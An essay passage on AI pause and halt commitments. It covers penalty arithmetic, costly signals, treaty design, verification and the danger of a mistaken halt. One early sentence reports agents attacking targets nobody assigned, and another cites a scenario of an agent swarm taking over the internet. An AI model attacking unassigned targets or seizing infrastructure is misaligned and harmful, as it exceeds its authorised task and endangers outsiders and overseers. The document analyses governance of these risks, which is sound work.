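Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a project despite evidence that it is failing, and by its builders' measures AI is succeeding. A profitable company that keeps training better models can justify further investment by the returns it expects, so "escalation" doesn't describe most of what AI companies are doing. This makes a promise to stop less reliable. If the obstacle were psychological error, a new chief executive or a better review process might remove it, but a new chief executive would inherit the same profits and reasons to continue.

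Safety is the exception, because a company whose agents attack targets that nobody assigned, as OpenAI's did, has evidence of failure by a measure it says it cares about. Continuing unchanged after several such incidents would be escalation of commitment in the ordinary sense.

The gravest risks also fall mostly on outsiders. In September, Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage by taking over the internet. The company responsible would probably pay only part of that. This weakens its reasons for stopping but gives outsiders a reason to make it stop, as sonic booms did with the American supersonic transport. The people of Oklahoma City could judge the booms for themselves, whereas most people have no direct experience of a dangerous AI model. An accident could change that quickly. Chernobyl, for example, helped end a German reactor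 project even though the reactor was of a completely different kind.

Most of the funding for frontier AI is private. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that recent Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors this fall. Congress ended the supersonic transport and Clinch River by declining to fund them, but it can't stop frontier AI that way. It would have to pass a law, because the work would continue if Congress did nothing.

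Private investors can pull out faster than Congress can legislate, but they do so when they expect to lose money, not when other people are in danger. Debt makes a pause harder because a company that has borrowed to build data centers owes interest whether or not it trains anything. That interest is only a transfer from society's point of view, but it adds to what the company must pay if it stops, and lenders who fear a default have a reason to lobby against a pause.

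The chips make a pause easier to accept because a company can use them for something else, whereas the half-built Concordes had no comparable second use. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause explains that it would affect only the training of new models. Companies could continue inference, which means running the models people already use. Customers would keep paying, and some of that money could cover the interest.

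But a company that keeps its chips running can also resume training quickly, and it can cheat. An inspector who visited Boeing's plant in the summer of 1971 could have seen that nobody was building a supersonic transport, but one in a data center would see the same machines running during a pause as before it.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a company has promised to pause, and its new model now meets the condition for doing so. Continuing would gain the company 100 units, but its own share of the expected harm would be 30 and the reputational damage from breaking its promise would be 20. Continuing leaves it 50 units better off than pausing, so it continues.

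If P is the total penalty for breaking the promise, the company gains by continuing as long as 100 − 30 − P is more than zero. To deter it, P has to exceed 70. Lost reputation accounts for 20, so a fine or some other penalty would have to add more than 50. If the expected harm to everyone, including the company, is 300, continuing would leave society worse off by 200, ignoring any benefit to customers, but the company would still choose to continue if P were below 70.

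A penalty just over 70 is enough only if the company is certain to be caught. If the chance is even, the whole cost of being caught has to exceed 140. If the model turns out to be worth 300 instead of 100, the penalty has to exceed 270 even when the company is certain to be caught. If courts made the company pay for more of the harm, so that its share rose from 30 to 90, a penalty just over 10 would be enough. None of this helps if the company can't pay. A firm that expects to go bankrupt unless it wins the race has little to fear from a fine that would also bankrupt it.

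Patell and Guest reach a similar condition when they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Like a promise to pause AI, this promise about how to use it tempts a state to break it later. In their model, a state that wants to dominate its rivals keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain.

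They divide costly signals, actions that support a promise by being expensive, into four kinds. The table applies each kind to the company above, with an added cost of 60.

| Kind of cost | Example for an AI company | Gain from continuing instead of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| No added cost | reputation alone | 50 |
| Sunk cost, which it pays now whatever it does later | a delay it has already completed | 50 |
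| Installment cost, which it pays later whatever it does | hosting evaluators every year | 50 |
| Tying hands, where it pays only if it breaks the promise | a fine | −10 |
| Reducible cost, which it pays now and recovers if it keeps the promise | a deposit with a third party | −10 |

Under the forward-looking test, sunk and installment costs can't bind a company because it pays them whatever it chooses. Anthropic's six-week delay may still be evidence of what its leaders believe. But in Patell and Guest's model, a state that planned to break its promise would pay the same sunk cost to look trustworthy. David Sacks's suspicion that the companies' September proposals were an election-season stunt is a version of this objection.

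Patell and Guest also describe two reasons why a penalty that works today may fail later. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI could make a country so rich and strong that a once-huge penalty looks trivial. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge, or their aims, can change, as when Reagan revived the B-1 after Carter stopped it. A fine fixed in dollars would be exposed to both problems. Patell and Guest suggest letting the deposit grow with the economy, and a fine could do so too.

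Their alternative is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the promise difficult or impossible to break. For example, an AI system might lack the dangerous abilities, or the chips might block certain work. A foreclosure guarantee doesn't depend on getting the penalty right, but the technology for it is immature. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such chips might take several years to develop.

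### Whether to pause alone

In the fall of 2026, several writers argued over whether a company should pause even if its rivals don't. Scott Alexander started the dispute by attacking a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters think careful companies should stop, worried employees should quit and worried countries should restrict AI, but have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

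Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks the best remaining hope is that the companies most worried about losing control of AI will be in the lead. They could then pause together at the critical moment and use their lead to work on safety. That hope would be lost if those companies stopped now or their most worried employees left. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) similarly argues that precautions require money and time that only a company with a lead can spare, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and take more risks.

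Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move the affected staff to safety work or products instead of dismissing them. If others didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

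This answers much of Alexander's objection, since the company would lose some of its lead but keep its staff and could return to the race. Irving also disputes that "we'll pause if you do" is an easier promise to get from a company. To keep it, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he thinks companies rarely do. Anthropic's current terms support his view, because they depend on what rivals do and the company admits it often won't know which situation it is in.

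Irving's pause has a similar problem when it is time to end it. Somebody has to decide whether rivals have paused too, and if the company decides, it will do so while losing ground every week. The company could reduce the problem by publishing an end date in advance, along with the actions by rivals that would make it extend the pause.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes Alexander's fallback from the opposite direction in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that building dangerous AI first so that the good side can use the lead well amounts to racing. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the careful companies. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

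The penalty calculation suggests this risk is serious. Alexander's fallback requires companies to stop when they have the most valuable models in the world and a lead they have spent years building. The gain from continuing would then be closer to 300 than to 100, and nothing in the plan raises the penalty for continuing. His fallback may still be better than the alternatives if no government acts, but it relies on the kind of promise with the least support in the history of other programs.

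The AI Futures Project would begin with a pause by the United States. Lifland writes that pausing AI research and development as soon as possible would buy time and "signal seriousness to China". The two countries could then negotiate a longer slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it can't see how to do this without China's cooperation.

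A pause is a more credible signal than a speech because it uses up part of the American lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a three-month pause would give up about half the lead. A government that only wanted to trick China into pausing might be unwilling to lose that much, though it might accept the loss if it expected to resume in secret while China remained paused. Chinese officials would have to consider that possibility, so they would want inspections as well as a signal.

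Earlier unilateral stops give little reason to expect that other countries would copy a unilateral AI halt. Other countries kept working on supersonic airliners and breeder reactors after Congress stopped the American programs. But the United States didn't stop those programs to persuade others to do the same, and it didn't offer them a deal.

### Distrust of the companies, and fear of an AI winter

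In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputes the common suspicions that the companies call for a slowdown to make their product sound powerful, to distract from the harm AI already does, or to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. He argues that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the companies worry just as much. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more.

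This is a good answer to the charge that the fear is fake, but it doesn't settle whether the companies should control the pace. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and still objects to letting an industry police itself when one of its leading firms is winning the race. The company in the calculation above is sincere about the harm and counts its own 30 honestly, but it still continues.

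Another objection is that a pause would last much longer than intended. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress in the short run depends on a self-reinforcing surge of investment. Investors are easily scared off, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money and interest disappear. After that, AI would improve only as fast as computer chips do. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is that valuable.

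Some stopped programs have been harder to revive than others. The supersonic transport became very expensive to revive within eight weeks of its cancellation, and American attempts to revive breeder reactors failed, but both technologies had a weak economic case before they were stopped. The B-1 came back once it seemed useful again, and its prototypes and suppliers were still available. AI looks more like the B-1 in this respect, especially if companies can earn money from existing models during a pause. Investors might still refuse to pay for ever larger data centers if they thought a government could forbid the training those centers were built for. That would be a drawback for someone who wants a short pause, though someone who wants a halt might welcome it.

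### Choices in designing a halt

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, is the most detailed of these proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run it through an executive council that could later admit other states. The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

| Size of training run | Rule |
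|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | the coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |

The ban would cover training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored sites. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing power. The next table compares the proposal with Patell and Guest's ideas and the earlier cases.

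| Choice | Earlier cases | Patell and Guest | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | the Pentagon excused its own overruns | Congress gets more say over a first strike | a council led by the United States and China |
| What happens if nobody acts | the SST and Clinch River lost their money | a penalty takes effect automatically | large training runs stay banned |
| Override | one official's certification saved Sentinel | useful against false alarms, but a violator could exploit it | the parties can change the thresholds |
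| Exit and restart | the B-1's surviving prototypes made revival faster | another country holds chips and can seize them | chips stay in monitored sites |
| Checking | Cheney didn't hear about the A-12's delays | nobody can easily prove that a secret model doesn't exist | chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers |

Whoever decides whether to halt should lose little by stopping. That rules out the developer and probably any agency whose main job is to help it win. The Federal Aviation Agency was responsible for Kennedy's supersonic transport and kept easing Boeing's specifications. By this standard, the council in the draft treaty is an odd choice, since its first members would be the two countries with the most to gain from AI. They would at least have a strong interest in catching each other's violations. But if both wanted to resume, they could agree to relax the limits,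 just as Britain and France could have agreed to drop Concorde's treaty.

The default may matter more than the exact level of the trigger. At present a company can train a larger model unless somebody stops it. Under a licensing law, it would need approval first, so delay or deadlock would keep the model untrained. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violation would bring back United Nations sanctions after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the council couldn't protect it just by blocking action.

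Nunn-McCurdy also makes stopping the default, but the Pentagon can override that default by certifying its own program. An override for an AI halt would need stricter conditions. It could require agreement from two bodies, one of them outside the government department that wants the model, and expire unless both renewed it. Both bodies should also have to publish their reasons. Secrecy would sometimes prevent publication, though the A-12 shows how easily secrecy also hides bad news.

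How hard it should be to leave a program and restart it depends on whether the aim is a pause or a halt. For a pause, Irving's idea of moving researchers to safety work keeps the team together and makes the pause easier to accept, but also easy to end early. For a halt, a government might want to disperse the chips or put them where it couldn't easily get them back. Patell and Guest suggest keeping chips in a foreign country and using them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. They concede that the owner might try to take them back by force. A government would also have to trust the host not to seize them without cause, which would be hard when the chips are so valuable.

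Research is the hardest activity to check. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, can see what a company's teams are doing if the company lets them. Inspectors can count chips, but Carlsmith (2026) warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that governments can't monitor better algorithms nearly as easily. As algorithms improve, a cheater can do more with the chips that inspectors have missed, so a treaty that was safe in its first year could be dangerous in its fifth even if nobody had acquired another chip. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but said that further advances could weaken it.

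### The danger of a mistaken halt

Anything that makes a commitment harder to break also makes it harder to abandon if it proves mistaken. The Concorde treaty kept Britain in the project when ministers doubted that it should continue. An AI treaty could similarly keep a halt in place after the reasons for it no longer applied.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, favors "building the brakes", which means making sure the world could slow AI down if the evidence called for it. He also lists ways that using the brakes could do harm. International control could concentrate power in a few hands. A badly designed halt could give ground to authoritarian states, delay the benefits of AI, or provoke a backlash that makes later safety rules harder to pass. Scher and colleagues concede that their halt, which could last decades, could bring several of these harms, including some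 risk of authoritarianism. They accept them because they think the alternative carries a substantial risk of human extinction. Grace goes further and calls the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" beside those of too little. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is very small, or that a halt could end in permanent tyranny, will not accept that comparison.

Restarting could be difficult even if everyone wanted to. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe). Rival countries would find it harder to cooperate on green-lighting, because judging whether a new model is safe may require them to share the algorithms behind it. Without a working approval procedure, a pause could become a lasting halt that nobody chose.

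A moderate penalty leaves some room to correct mistakes. Suppose the total penalty in the earlier calculation is 80. If the company's share of the expected harm is 30, it loses 10 by continuing, so it pauses. If new evidence then cuts that share to 5, it gains 15 by continuing, even after the penalty. A penalty of 200 would have kept it paused in both cases. But the company makes its own estimate of the harm, and it will continue as soon as it believes its share is below 20. Self-justification could bias that estimate, as Bowen and Radzicki suggested it does with estimates of a project's costs.

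For that reason, the decision to resume needs an outside judge as much as the decision to stop. A treaty could require a review at fixed intervals by scientists who don't work for the developers, and let a state leave after giving enough notice for the others to respond. It could also fund safety research throughout the halt, so that the reviewers had new evidence. If the treaty lapsed unless all its members renewed it, a mistaken halt would end on its own, but one government could end a necessary halt by refusing to renew. If it continued until they all agreed to lift it, one government could keep a mistaken halt in place for years. The choice depends on which error would be harder to survive, and people will disagree about that if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.
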